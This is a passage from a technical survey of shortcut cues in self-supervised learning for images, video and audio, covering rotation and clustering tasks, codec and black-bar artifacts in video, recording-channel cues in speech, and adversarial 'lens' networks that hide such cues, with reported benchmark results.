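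Gidaris and colleagues argued that a network can hardly recognize rotations without first learning to recognize objects and their parts. As evidence, they mapped where in an image the network's activations were strongest. The maps highlighted eyes, noses, tails and heads, and resembled the maps from a network trained with object labels. Such maps show where a network responds but not what it has learned, and a network that responds to an eye may have learned little about the rest of the animal.

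The downstream results are stronger evidence. With AlexNet, rotation reached 54.4 in PASCAL detection, compared with 53.2 for jigsaw puzzles and 51.4 for counting, and it needed no special treatment of the images. Its advantage was larger in linear evaluation on ImageNet, where features from the last convolutional layer gave an accuracy of 36.5% for rotation, 29.6% for patch position, 27.1% for jigsaw puzzles and 25.7% for counting. At least for AlexNet, choosing a task with fewer leaks worked better than repairing one with many.

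### Clustering by color

In patch, jigsaw and rotation tasks, the right answers are set before training begins. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCluster, a method in which the network helps to produce the answers. DeepCluster runs every photograph through the encoder and groups similar output vectors using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It then trains the network to predict each photograph's cluster, and repeats both steps with the updated network. This can work because even an untrained convolutional network preserves some useful information. A classifier trained on the output of an AlexNet with random weights reaches about 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%.

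The clusters may follow whatever is easiest to see. If the early clusters separate green photographs from blue ones, the network learns to detect green and blue, and the next clusters may follow color even more closely. When Caron and colleagues trained on ordinary color images, most of the first-layer filters responded only to color, which the researchers considered of little use for classifying objects.

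They therefore processed all images with Sobel filters, which compute how sharply brightness changes around each pixel. Evenly colored areas become blank whatever their color, and outlines stand out. After this change, the first-layer filters detected edges. As with color dropping in the patch task, the drawback is that the encoder can't learn to use color even where it matters.

DeepCluster also needed protection against collapse, since putting every photograph in one cluster makes the prediction task trivial. Caron and colleagues refilled empty clusters by splitting others and sampled photographs so that large clusters did not dominate training. These measures would not prevent clustering by color, because color can divide a collection into many well-filled groups.

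Whether color is harmful depends on what else the network has to learn. *Multi-Modal Deep Clustering* tested Sobel filters, which remove color, on CIFAR-10. The filters improved results when the network was trained only on clustering, but worsened them when it also had to predict rotations. The paper's explanation is that rotation prediction makes the network attend to objects, and color then becomes a useful additional cue. If so, it is better to train the network on a task that requires learning about objects than to remove color.

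Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2019) also combined the two tasks in *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data*, training one network to predict both the rotation and the cluster of each of 96 million Flickr photographs. They did this mainly for stability, because cluster labels change during training and depend on the mix of photographs, while rotation labels stay fixed.

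### Does pretext accuracy predict usefulness?

The jigsaw and counting experiments show that a better pretext score can come with a worse encoder, but the task itself also changed in those experiments. A puzzle without gaps is easier than one with gaps, so 98% accuracy on the first and 88% on the second are not directly comparable. A fairer check of whether pretext accuracy predicts usefulness keeps the task fixed and changes something else.

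Gidaris and colleagues did this within a single training run. Every 20 passes through CIFAR-10, they measured how well a new classifier could recognize objects from the network's features. Rotation accuracy and object accuracy rose together, though object accuracy leveled off early. Object accuracy also depended heavily on which layer the features came from. In a network with four blocks of layers, a classifier reached 89.06% using the output of the second block, 86.21% using the third and only 61.73% using the fourth, which is closest to the rotation prediction. Gidaris and colleagues assume that the later layers become specialized for rotation. Rotation accuracy is measured for the network as a whole, so researchers can't use it to choose between these layers.

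Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, kept the task fixed and changed the architecture. They trained six kinds of network on rotation, jigsaw puzzles, patch position and a task called exemplar, in which distorted copies of a photograph should get similar vectors. Some of the networks differed only in small details, such as whether they set negative numbers to zero just before the final averaging. Kolesnikov and colleagues reported that such variants performed similarly on the pretext task. In linear evaluation on ImageNet, however, removing this step from the ResNet50 v2 network lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 33.7% after exemplar training and from 43.8% to 38.6% after rotation training. In networks four times as wide, the variant without it was slightly ahead after rotation training, 48.2% to 47.6%.

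Which task did best also depended on the architecture. At one width, rotation scored 50.4% and patch position 45.0% with RevNet50, but with ResNet50 v1 rotation scored 43.4% and patch position 50.5%. Rotation's lead with AlexNet therefore doesn't show that it is the better task in general.

The network VGG19 did much worse than the others after all four kinds of pretext training, although it performs about as well as ResNet50 when trained with labels. Kolesnikov and colleagues suspect this is because VGG19 lacks skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and may preserve information that the pretext task doesn't need. If this is right, two networks can solve a task equally well, even by the same shortcut, and still differ in how much other information reaches the layer that researchers keep.

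Reading notes on the paper, also titled *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2023), summarize its overall result as showing that pretext performance does not predict downstream performance. This result and the rotation curves suggest that pretext accuracy can help track one network's progress on one task, but is unreliable for choosing between tasks, repairs or architectures. In practice, researchers use labels to make those choices. Caron and colleagues, for example, chose DeepCluster's training options based on its accuracy in classifying PASCAL photographs.

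### Estimating a task's value before training

Choosing by downstream results is expensive, because each candidate task requires a full training run. Jia, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task*, propose to estimate the result from a small trial. They treat a pretext task as an assumption about the data, such as "changing the brightness of a photograph does not change what it shows," and estimate downstream accuracy as a product of three proportions:

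accuracy ≈ learnability × reliability × completeness.

Learnability is the share of images on which a trained model obeys the assumption. Reliability is the share of those images for which the assumption is true. Completeness is the share of images meeting both conditions that the model classifies correctly. If these shares were 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the estimate would be about 43%, despite near-perfect performance on the pretext task. Shortcuts mostly appear as low completeness, because the model satisfies the assumption without learning what the downstream task needs.

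The trial uses 50 unlabeled and five labeled images per class. Jia and colleagues train one small model on the pretext task and another on the labels, and use the second model's predictions in place of the unknown true labels. To get class predictions from the pretext model, they average the vectors it produces for the labeled images of each class, then assign each unlabeled image to the class with the nearest average.

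The method was tested on 115 pretext tasks, made from 11 image changes such as cropping, rotation and brightness at different strengths. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between estimated accuracy and accuracy after full self-supervised training was 0.820. With only reliability and completeness it was 0.808, so learnability, or how well the model learned the pretext task, added almost nothing to the estimate. With learnability alone, the correlation was 0.224.

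Learnability may be especially uninformative for the tasks in this test. All of them reward a model for giving the same output for two altered copies of an image, and a collapsed model does that perfectly. Some are also trivial by design. A brightness change of strength zero leaves the two copies identical, so there is nothing to learn.

None of the 115 tasks involves solving puzzles, counting or predicting a rotation. "Rotation" here means training the model to ignore the angle, whereas Gidaris and colleagues trained theirs to predict it. Many of the tasks also apply the same change at similar strengths, so the correlation rests on less independent evidence than the number 115 suggests. The method also needs labels, though only 50 for CIFAR-10, and these tie the estimate to one downstream task. A pretext task that scores badly for recognizing CIFAR-10's objects could still suit another use.

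## Cues in video and sound: black bars, codecs and recording channels, since 2018

Each frame of a video can carry the same cues as a photograph, including the color fringes left by a lens. Video also has cues in how pixels change between frames, and a soundtrack carries traces of the room, the microphone and the software that compressed it. Several video pretext tasks have only two possible answers, so a cue that provides one bit of information is enough to solve them.

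### Forward or backward

In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time* (2018), Wei, Lim and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a video was running forward or backward. They hoped that it would have to learn how things move, for example that water falls and people mostly walk forward. The network received optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between frames, instead of the frames themselves.

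On UCF101, a collection of short clips of 101 human actions, the network was right 98% of the time. This was suspiciously high, since people shown 20 frames from two other video collections were right only 81% and 83% of the time. About 46% of the UCF101 clips have black bars around the picture. Compression leaves the bars slightly brighter than pure black, and their brightness changes over time in a pattern that looks different in reverse. The flow estimate registers these changes as motion. When Wei and colleagues set the bars to pure black, accuracy fell to 90%.

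They then used features from the network's last layers to group the 1,000 test clips it had classified most confidently. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. The network had apparently learned that people make these camera movements more often than the reverse ones. On a subset of clips that could be stabilized, removing the camera motion lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%. Unlike the residue in the bars, this cue is a real regularity in how people film, so a program for detecting reversed footage might reasonably use it.

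Compression could also leave traces in the picture itself that reveal the direction of time. H.264, a compression format (codec) common in online video, stores many frames as changes from other frames, often earlier ones. Wei and colleagues collected 16,900 shots that had never passed through such a codec and encoded copies of them forward and backward. If H.264 left a usable trace, a network trained on forward-encoded copies should do badly on backward-encoded ones, where the trace would indicate the wrong direction. The network's accuracy was 58.9% on forward-encoded copies and 58.8% on backward-encoded ones. This is good evidence against a trace in the optical flow, but a network that sees the pixels might still find one.

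After pretraining on cleaned UCF101 clips, the network reached 86.3% accuracy when retrained to classify actions, compared with 79.3% from random weights. The comparison does not include a network pretrained on the untreated clips, so it shows that the task is useful but not that removing the cues improved the encoder. The same is true of the results for Doersch and colleagues' color repairs.

The task of telling whether a video is playing forward or backward is again used to test and train models that answer questions about video. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), ten people watched each clip in both directions. They were right 61.1% of the time on back-and-forth movements and 81.3% to 85.1% on other kinds of motion, so the benchmark leaves out the back-and-forth clips. Those clips could still help detect shortcuts, because a model that does well where people can barely tell the difference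 is probably using an artifact.

*Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) trains models on selected UCF101 videos. It joins a clip and its reversed copy with two seconds of black between them, and the model must identify the reversed one. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) adds forward-or-backward questions to instruction-tuning data. Black bars and camera movements could reveal the answers in these tasks too, and the 2018 tests would show whether they do.

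### Playback speed

In *SpeedNet* (2020), Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues trained a network to tell normal playback from playback at about twice the speed. They sped up clips by dropping frames, which can change the rhythm of compression artifacts. Suppose a codec stores a complete picture every 12 frames and the brightness jumps slightly each time. Dropping every other frame makes the jumps come every six frames, so the network can recognize the faster clip from the spacing of the jumps rather than from motion.

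The researchers also didn't want the network to rely only on how far things move between frames. A person walking close to the camera moves farther across the picture than one walking at the same speed in the distance. A simple network given only the average amount of motion in each frame was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

They used three defenses:

- The program resizes each clip to a random size between 64 and 336 pixels. The blur hides some compression artifacts, and the varying size makes the amount of motion in pixels less informative.
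- It drops frames at random instead of at regular intervals. For a speed factor f, it drops each frame with probability 1 − 1/f, with f between 1 and 1.2 for normal clips and between 1.7 and 2.2 for fast ones. Normal clips therefore lose up to 17% of their frames, and fast ones lose 41% to 55%.
- Every training batch contains both the normal and the fast version of each clip.

Benaim and colleagues checked whether the defenses worked by testing the network on two collections. Kinetics, which they also used for training, has videos at 25 frames per second. Need for Speed has 100 videos shot at 240 frames per second, from which they kept every tenth frame for normal speed and every twentieth for fast playback. Both versions skip frames, so skipping doesn't distinguish them.

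| Defenses used in training | Accuracy on Kinetics (%) | Accuracy on Need for Speed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 57.4 |
| Resizing | 90.0 | 57.7 |
| Resizing and random dropping | 88.2 | 59.3 |
| All three | 75.6 | 73.6 |

Without defenses, the network was nearly perfect on Kinetics and not much better than chance on the other videos. With all three defenses, it did about equally well on both. Putting both versions of a clip in the same batch made by far the largest difference, although the table doesn't show whether it would work alone. It isn't obvious why this helps so much, since each version carries the same artifacts in any batch. Benaim and colleagues note that Gidaris and colleagues found a similar arrangement critical for rotation prediction.

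The network trained without defenses failed at the same task on new footage, which is clearer evidence of a shortcut than a drop in pretext accuracy alone. The evidence about the encoder is weaker. Pretraining with all three defenses raised action classification accuracy on UCF101 from 73.8% to 81.1%, but the comparison did not include an encoder pretrained without them.

*The Pulse of Motion* (2026) extends the task from two speeds to a continuous estimate of how many frames correspond to a second of real motion, and uses that estimate to check videos made by generative models. A shortcut would do more direct damage here, because people want the estimate itself.

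### Matching sound to picture

Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Objects that Sound*, trained a network to tell whether one video frame and one second of audio come from the same moment of one video or from different videos. To do this, the network should have to learn, for example, what a violin looks like and what it sounds like.

The obvious way to make matching and mismatched pairs of video frames and audio clips creates a shortcut. For a matching pair, the program picks a frame and takes the audio centered on it. At 25 frames per second, the middle of the audio always falls on a multiple of 0.04 seconds. For a mismatched pair, the program takes audio from any point in another video, so the middle usually falls between frames. The network apparently learned to detect this difference, probably from traces of MPEG encoding or of resampling the audio, and could then identify many mismatched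 pairs from the audio alone.

Arandjelović and Zisserman fixed this by sampling the audio for mismatched pairs at multiples of 0.04 seconds too. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 81.9%, but retrieval of related images and sounds improved by 1–2%. A network that detected the timing cue perfectly would have scored close to 100%, so the cue was probably hard to detect or present in only some recordings. The small gain in retrieval suggests the network had learned a good deal about objects despite the shortcut.

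Matching accuracy can also improve without a sampling error. When Arandjelović and Zisserman gave the network 25 frames instead of one, its matching accuracy rose to 84.7%, and with one frame plus optical flow it was 84.9%. Neither version was better at retrieval. They suggest that the networks matched changes in motion, such as fingers moving on a guitar, to changes in sound, which reduced the need to learn what a guitar is.

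An earlier version of the matching task avoided the timing cue by accident, because its program randomly shifted the audio by up to a second in both matching and mismatched pairs. Random shifts can't be used this way for synchronization, because the network has to find the time offset between sound and picture.

### Codecs as clocks

In synchronization, a codec can give away the offset if it leaves traces that show where in the original clip an excerpt begins. If the sound starts at time tₐ and the picture at time tᵥ, the offset is

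Δ = tₐ − tᵥ.

This is the same subtraction that solves the patch task when lens fringes show where each patch lies. Knowing even one of the two times narrows down the answer. For example, if the picture starts at the beginning of the clip, the sound can't start earlier.

In 2022, researchers building a synchronization model tested for such traces by training a small network to predict where a random five-second excerpt began within a ten-second clip. The network chose from 50 start times spaced 0.1 seconds apart. It shouldn't be able to identify the right one, because nothing in an ordinary scene shows when the recording began. For the audio tests, the researchers used random noise, which has no content to learn from.

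| Format | First guess correct (%) | Correct within five guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video, MPEG-4 Part 2 | 27.2 | 77.1 |
| Video, H.264 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| Video, ProRes | 2.7 | 13.4 |
| Audio, AAC at 44,100 Hz | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Audio, AAC at 22,050 Hz | 23.0 | 74.3 |
| Audio, AAC at 16,000 Hz | 6.3 | 19.3 |
| Audio, lossless at 22,050 Hz | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| Chance | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The video result is probably due to how the codecs store frames. By default, the widely used program ffmpeg stores a complete picture every 12 frames in MPEG-4 Part 2 and records only changes in between, which leaves a visible repeating pattern. The pattern shows where in the cycle an excerpt starts but not which cycle it is, which may be why the network did so much better with five guesses than with one. H.264 places its complete pictures less regularly, depending on the scene, and ProRes compresses every frame separately.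 The network, which worked from the pixels, scored low on H.264, in agreement with Wei and colleagues' finding on the direction of time.

The researchers don't know why AAC, a common audio format, reveals the time so clearly. They recommend a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz, which weakens the trace without removing it. For video they recommend H.264, but converting an existing MPEG-4 Part 2 file to H.264 doesn't help, presumably because the earlier compression artifacts are already in the pixels.

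This matters for LRS3, a collection of TED talks that researchers often use to test synchronization, because its official files are in MPEG-4 Part 2. The researchers instead trained their model on the original H.264 videos, downloaded from YouTube, with audio at 16,000 Hz. On full-frame video, the model chose among 21 offsets and was within 0.2 seconds of the right one 96.9% of the time. A model can therefore score high on LRS3 without the rhythm of MPEG-4 Part 2, though that rhythm may have raised some scores. The researchers also took both the audio and video excerpts from inside a longer clip, because padding with silence or blank frames would have revealed that the streams were out of sync.

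Current models that answer questions about video can infer the sound from the picture. If a dog is visibly barking, a model may report barking even when the video is silent. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) tests models such as Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen3-Omni for this by shifting, muting or swapping the soundtrack. It also trains a version of Qwen3-Omni on altered videos. If only the altered soundtracks go through an extra round of compression in that kind of training, the model could learn to detect the codec traces left by editing instead of comparing sound and picture.

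### Recording channels in speech

A speech encoder should give similar vectors to two recordings of the same person. Without speaker labels, the easiest way to get two samples of one voice is to cut them from a single recording. But these samples also share the channel, meaning the room's echo, the microphone and the background noise. An encoder trained to match them can match the channels instead of the voices.

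Huh, Heo and colleagues (2020), in *Augmentation adversarial training for self-supervised speaker recognition*, studied recording-channel cues using over a million excerpts from celebrity interviews on YouTube. Each batch contained two separate 1.8-second segments from each of 200 recordings. Given one segment, the encoder had to find the other segment from the same recording among 200 candidates. Choosing correctly takes about 7.6 bits of information, which a distinctive mix of echo and noise could easily supply.

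They weakened the cue by adding different noise and a different simulated room to each segment. The input to the encoder becomes

x ∗ R + N,

where x is the segment, R describes how a room echoes, N is noise and ∗ is convolution, the operation that applies the echo to the sound. The two segments then appear to come from different places.

However, the original echo and noise are still present underneath. The encoder may also keep information about the simulated channel, as long as that doesn't stop it from matching the voices. Huh and colleagues therefore added adversarial training, in which a second network tries to detect the channel from the encoder's output and the encoder learns to prevent this. It works as follows:

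1. The program makes a third input by giving the second segment the same noise and echo as the first.
2. A classifier receives pairs of encoder outputs and learns to tell whether the two inputs had the same added noise and echo or different ones. Both kinds of pair come from the same recording and the same speaker, so neither the voice nor the original channel can give the answer.
3. With the classifier fixed, the program updates the encoder to match voices and also to make the classifier's answers worse. It does this by reversing the sign of the gradient that passes from the classifier to the encoder.

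The encoder's loss is

L = L(speaker) − λ L(channel),

where L(channel) is the classifier's error and λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to hiding the channel.

The next table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts recordings of different speakers as a match as often as it rejects recordings of the same speaker. The second test collection, VOiCES, contains speech recorded by distant microphones in noisy rooms. Each figure is an average over three runs with the better of the two speaker losses that Huh and colleagues tried.

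| Training | Error on VoxCeleb1 (%) | Error on VOiCES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 25.37 | 32.21 |
| Noise | 14.73 | 18.82 |
| Noise or echo | 11.60 | 10.93 |
| Noise and echo | 9.56 | 5.65 |
| Noise and echo, with adversarial training | 8.65 | 4.96 |

Without augmentation, the encoder did much worse on VoxCeleb1 than i-vectors, an older statistical method that also needs no speaker labels and had an error of 15.28%. Augmentation with noise and echo lowered the encoder's error by nearly 16 points, and adversarial training lowered it by another 0.9. Adversarial training helped more when the augmentation was weaker. For example, when only one of the two segments had added noise or echo, adversarial training lowered the error from 16.43% to 11.35%.

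These results fit the idea that the encoder had been matching channels, but augmentation also gives a network more varied training data, which can help even without a shortcut. Because the two segments in step 2 always share their original channel, the classifier never learns to detect real differences between recordings. Huh and colleagues expect an encoder that ignores simulated channels to ignore real ones too. The lower error on VOiCES, which they didn't use in training, supports this.

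### Backgrounds that stay the same

In contrastive video learning, two clips from one video usually show the same room or sports field, so an encoder can match them by the background and ignore what the people are doing. Slowly changing features, of which the background is an extreme case, can also dominate when models predict future representations.

The usual downstream test can hide this. *Removing the Background by Adding the Background* (2020) points out that an action classifier trained with only three frames per video can reach 85% on UCF101. Wei and colleagues' network, which was given only motion, reached 86.3%. The two networks differ in other ways, but the scores suggest that an encoder could do well on UCF101, where the background is a useful feature, while learning very little about movement.

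*Removing the Background by Adding the Background* tries to make encoders less dependent on it by blending a still frame into every frame of a video. The encoder then learns to give the altered and the original video similar outputs. If xₜ is the frame at time t, s is the still frame and w is its weight in the blend, the altered frame is

yₜ = (1 − w)xₜ + ws.

The still frame cancels when one altered frame is subtracted from the next:

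yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = (1 − w)(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ).

With w = 0.3, for example, the differences between frames keep the same pattern at 70% of their original strength, while the static picture can look quite different. An encoder that relies on motion can therefore match the two versions more easily than one that relies on the scene. This works less well if the still frame comes from the same video and the camera doesn't move, because blending then leaves the background almost unchanged.

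*Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging* (2021) builds positive pairs that have the same motion but different backgrounds, so the background no longer helps to match them.

A still image of the foreground can also reveal an action. For example, a person holding a violin is probably playing it, whatever the room looks like. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) uses two action recognition tests to separate the effect of the background from that of the foreground's appearance. The first keeps the moving foreground and replaces the background with another image. The second repeats a single frame from such a video, so there is no motion. A model that still recognizes the action in the second test must be using the appearance of the foreground. Replacing backgrounds during training would not prevent this.

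## Training a network to remove shortcuts, 2018 to 2020

Researchers can remove a cue by hand only after they notice it. Even the adversarial classifier that Huh and colleagues trained on speech targeted only the recording channel, which they had chosen beforehand. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried training a second network to find and hide the cues. This worked very well on small, strong cues planted in images as a test. On ordinary photographs it improved encoders by a few points, but it did not help on ImageNet when SimCLR's augmentations were already in use.

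### Hiding the traces of a task

Jenni and Favaro (2018), in *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts*, trained a classifier to tell intact photographs from damaged ones. They hoped that it would have to learn what objects look like. But editing pixels directly leaves marks that a network can detect without knowing anything about objects, so they damaged a compressed form of the photograph instead:

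1. An autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it, turns the photograph into an eight-by-eight grid of vectors. Each vector describes a patch of 18 by 18 pixels.
2. The program replaces about half of the vectors with local averages.
3. A repair network helps to rebuild the image. It can change only the damaged places, and it is too small to restore everything that is missing.
4. The classifier judges whether the image is intact, while the repair network learns to mislead it.

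The repaired image has plausible texture up close, but the parts of its objects no longer fit together. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier's features reached 79.94% accuracy. Without the repair network, the damage was easy to see and accuracy fell to 54.74%.

Rebuilding an image also leaves faint patterns in its pixels. Jenni and Favaro dealt with these by hand, running the intact photographs through the autoencoder too so that both kinds of image carried the same patterns. When they used the original photographs instead, accuracy fell to 74.99%.

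A later method still needed this kind of manual repair. In *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* (2020), Jenni, Jin and Favaro trained a classifier to recognize whether a photograph had been rotated, warped, partly repainted or left alone. The repainting network received only a thin border around the area it had to fill, and it was trained to mislead the classifier. This did not stop the classifier from recognizing the network's processing traces, so they replaced a patch in half of the unaltered photographs with a faithful copy made by the same network. The traces then no longer identified repainted images.

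### The lens

A repair network hides traces that the pretext task creates. Other cues, such as watermarks and color fringes, are already in the original photograph. Minderer and colleagues addressed these with a small image-to-image network, which they called a lens, that slightly alters each photograph before it goes to the pretext network.

Let x be the photograph, y the pretext label, G the lens, F the pretext network and T the pretext loss. The pretext network learns to minimize

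T(F(G(x)), y),

while the lens learns to minimize

−T(F(G(x)), y) + λ‖G(x) − x‖².

Because of the minus sign, the lens lowers its loss by making the task harder. The last term is a reconstruction penalty, which grows with the squared change to each pixel, and λ sets its weight. The lens leaves the photograph unchanged if λ is very large, but if λ is zero it can erase the photograph and make the task impossible.

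Between these extremes, the lens has to raise the pretext loss as much as possible while changing the image as little as possible. Minderer and colleagues assumed that the features a network uses first would also be the easiest for such an adversary to attack. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a watermark covers 1% of a photograph, changing those pixels by 0.5 gives an average squared change of 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 across the image. If the network relied on the watermark, this small change could be enough to spoil its answer, whereas hiding an entire dog would require a much larger change.

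The lens is trained without the downstream task, so it may remove information useful for that task. Minderer and colleagues therefore combined features from the original and lensed images for the downstream classifier. If the lens removes a dog's eyes, for example, the original image still shows them, and the lensed image supplies features that the network learned to extract without relying on the eyes.

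### Cues planted in CIFAR-10

Minderer and colleagues tested the lens on cues they controlled. They trained encoders to predict the rotation of CIFAR-10 photographs, after adding either an arrow or a color shift that revealed the rotation. They then measured how well the encoders' features worked for classifying objects.

| Photographs in pretraining | Accuracy without lens (%) | Accuracy with lens (%) |
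|---|---|---|
| With an arrow | 17.8 | 76.8 |
| With a color shift | 19.3 | 73.5 |

Accuracy was 81.8% with clean photographs. Either cue, the arrow or the color shift, reduced it to below 20%, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The lens recovered 92% of the lost accuracy with the arrow and 87% with the color shift.

This is stronger evidence of harm than most of the earlier studies provide, because the clean and altered photographs differ only in the cue. It also shows that the lens can work without anyone specifying the cue. But a planted cue is easy for the lens to remove because it appears throughout the training set and always gives the right answer. Natural watermarks appear in only a few photographs, and color fringes from a camera lens are often too faint to help solve the pretext task.

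### Gains on ordinary photographs

On ImageNet, Minderer and colleagues tested four pretext tasks: rotation, patch position, jigsaw puzzles and exemplar matching. The lens improved the encoder for all four, by 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points. (The paper's list of tasks swaps two citations, crediting patch position to Noroozi and Favaro and jigsaw puzzles to Doersch and colleagues.)

These gains are much smaller than those on planted cues. Natural shortcuts may do less damage, or the lens may miss many of them.

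The lens might also help simply because harder training images make a network more robust. Minderer and colleagues therefore compared it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way of attacking a network. FGSM computes how the loss would change with each pixel value and moves every value a small step in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓT).

FGSM makes the task harder without a trained lens. But it can change each pixel value by at most ε, so when ε is small it can't hide a dark logo on a light background. Overall, training with FGSM did not match the lens. This makes it less likely that an arbitrary adversarial change would have worked as well, though the lens also produces more varied changes than FGSM, which could help even where there is no shortcut to remove.

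The lens also improved encoders trained on frames from YouTube videos. This is a useful check because ImageNet is organized around objects, while video frames can contain captions, channel logos and scenes with no clear subject. Captions and logos, like watermarks, are a particular risk for rotation prediction.

### What the lens changed

The lens outputs an image, so people can compare it with the original to see what changed. Minderer and colleagues found that the lens made different changes for each task.

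| Pretext task | What the lens changed | How it could give away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Watermarks and animal heads | Both have a usual upright direction |
| Exemplar matching | Color across the whole image | Copies of one photograph have similar colors |
| Patch position | Color fringes | Fringes show where a patch lay in the photograph |
| Jigsaw puzzles | Colors near the tile borders | Neighboring tiles have similar colors where they meet |

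For the patch position task, Doersch and colleagues had shown that a separate network could use fringes to locate a single patch, but not whether the network that compares two patches also used them. The lens was trained against the network that compares patches, and it learned to alter the fringes without being given them as a target. This shows that the network is sensitive to fringes, but not how much of its accuracy depends on them.

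Animal heads are a harder case because whether they are a harmful shortcut depends on the photographs. Jenni and colleagues trained on CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which the eyes and mouth always have the same orientation. A network can identify the rotation from one eye, and predicting rotation produced significantly worse features on CelebA than predicting other changes to the image. In a varied collection like ImageNet, a network that looks for heads has to recognize many kinds of animal, so covering the heads might remove the shortcut but also keep the network from learning useful features. Combining original and lensed features helps with this only if the encoder has learned to represent heads.

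### Where the lens fell short

Minderer and colleagues trained with several values of λ and reported the one with the best downstream accuracy. This favors the lens slightly, because the best of several runs is partly lucky. If they had tried five equally good values, the best result would be expected to lie about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so luck could explain a gain of 1.8 points only if the standard deviation were about 1.5 points. That would be a lot for linear evaluation on ImageNet, so the gains are probably real. The larger problem is that although the lens automates the search for cues, setting its strength λ this way still requires human labels.

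Removing cues that fill the image also produces a large penalty. In the earlier example, erasing the watermark gave an average squared change of 0.0025. Shifting the color of the whole photograph by only 0.1 gives 0.01, four times as much, and doubling the shift quadruples the penalty. The lens did alter color across the image for exemplar matching, presumably because color was such a strong cue in that task. But Minderer and colleagues still needed color standardization, a hand-designed step that evens out differences in overall color.

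Adding the lens to SimCLR brought no gain in linear evaluation on ImageNet. The abstract's claim that lensed training did better "in all tested cases" therefore holds for the four older tasks but not for SimCLR, which was replacing them. One likely reason is that SimCLR's random cropping and color distortion already disrupt many of the cues that a lens would remove. They don't require training a second network, and color distortion can alter a whole image as easily as one corner.

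### Lenses for labeled data

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists the lens among methods that leave cues in the dataset but try to keep a model from learning them. The most direct successor applies it to ordinary training with human labels. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, split the lens into two networks. One outputs a map A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that marks where the cue is. The other outputs a replacement image R. The altered image is

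I′ = A·R + (1 − A)·I,

where I is the original. Instead of penalizing the size of each pixel change, they penalize the area:

penalty = max(ρ, average of A) − ρ.

The lens can change a share ρ of the image without penalty, and can replace a marked pixel completely with no extra penalty. This suits logos and watermarks, which are small but may need large changes.

They planted cues in the training images and tested the classifiers on clean ones. The figures are averages over three runs.

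| Training images | Accuracy without lens (%) | Accuracy with lens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no planted cue | 75.1 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose color gives the class | 28.5 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose position gives the class | 41.9 | 69.0 |
| Geese and pelicans, no planted cue | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| Geese and pelicans, logo | 51.9 | 74.1 |
| Geese and pelicans, text across the image | 52.4 | 61.0 |

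The lens removed small cues well but recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to text spread over the whole image. The 2020 lens had the same weakness, despite using a different penalty. Müller and colleagues conclude that the lens does no harm when there is no cue. But on geese and pelicans, accuracy was 2.8 points lower with the lens, and although the uncertainty ranges overlap, three runs are too few to rule out a real drop.

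The area limit needs tuning too. For the dot whose position gives the class, the best ρ was about 2.5% of the image, or 26 pixels, roughly the size of the dot. A user who doesn't know what the cue is won't know its size either. Müller and colleagues chose ρ using clean test images, which they didn't have for chest x-rays. There they relied on heat maps, in which the classifier's attention moved from text in the corners to areas that included the lungs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that diagnoses improved.

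Training also oscillated, as it can in any such adversarial setup. Once the lens had removed a cue, the classifier stopped using it. Removing the cue then no longer hurt the classifier but still added to the lens's penalty for altering the image, so the cue returned. Giving the classifier an unaltered copy of each image as well reduced these swings.

### From removing cues to making views

Other researchers kept the adversary but changed its task. *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) trains a network to hide parts of an image from the encoder, and finds that masks covering meaningful regions help much more than random ones. Robinson and colleagues instead alter the encoder's output vectors, because changing an image's meaning through its pixels is very difficult.

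Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, used an adversary to replace hand-designed augmentations in contrastive learning. They cite the lens as related work. Their viewmaker takes an image and some random noise and outputs a change P to add to the image, so that it can make two different views of the same photograph. The program rescales P so that the sum of its absolute values is

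‖P‖₁ = εCWH,

where C, W and H are the numbers of color channels, columns and rows. With ε = 0.05, each value changes by 0.05 on average. The lens could leave an image alone if a change wasn't worth its penalty, but a viewmaker always has to spend its whole budget.

On CIFAR-10, training with viewmaker views gave 84.5% accuracy, close to the 86.2% from SimCLR's hand-designed views. Random noise of the same strength gave only 52.0%, so the adversarial training was essential. *Multispectral Contrastive Learning with Viewmaker Networks* (2023) extended the method to images with more than the usual three color bands.

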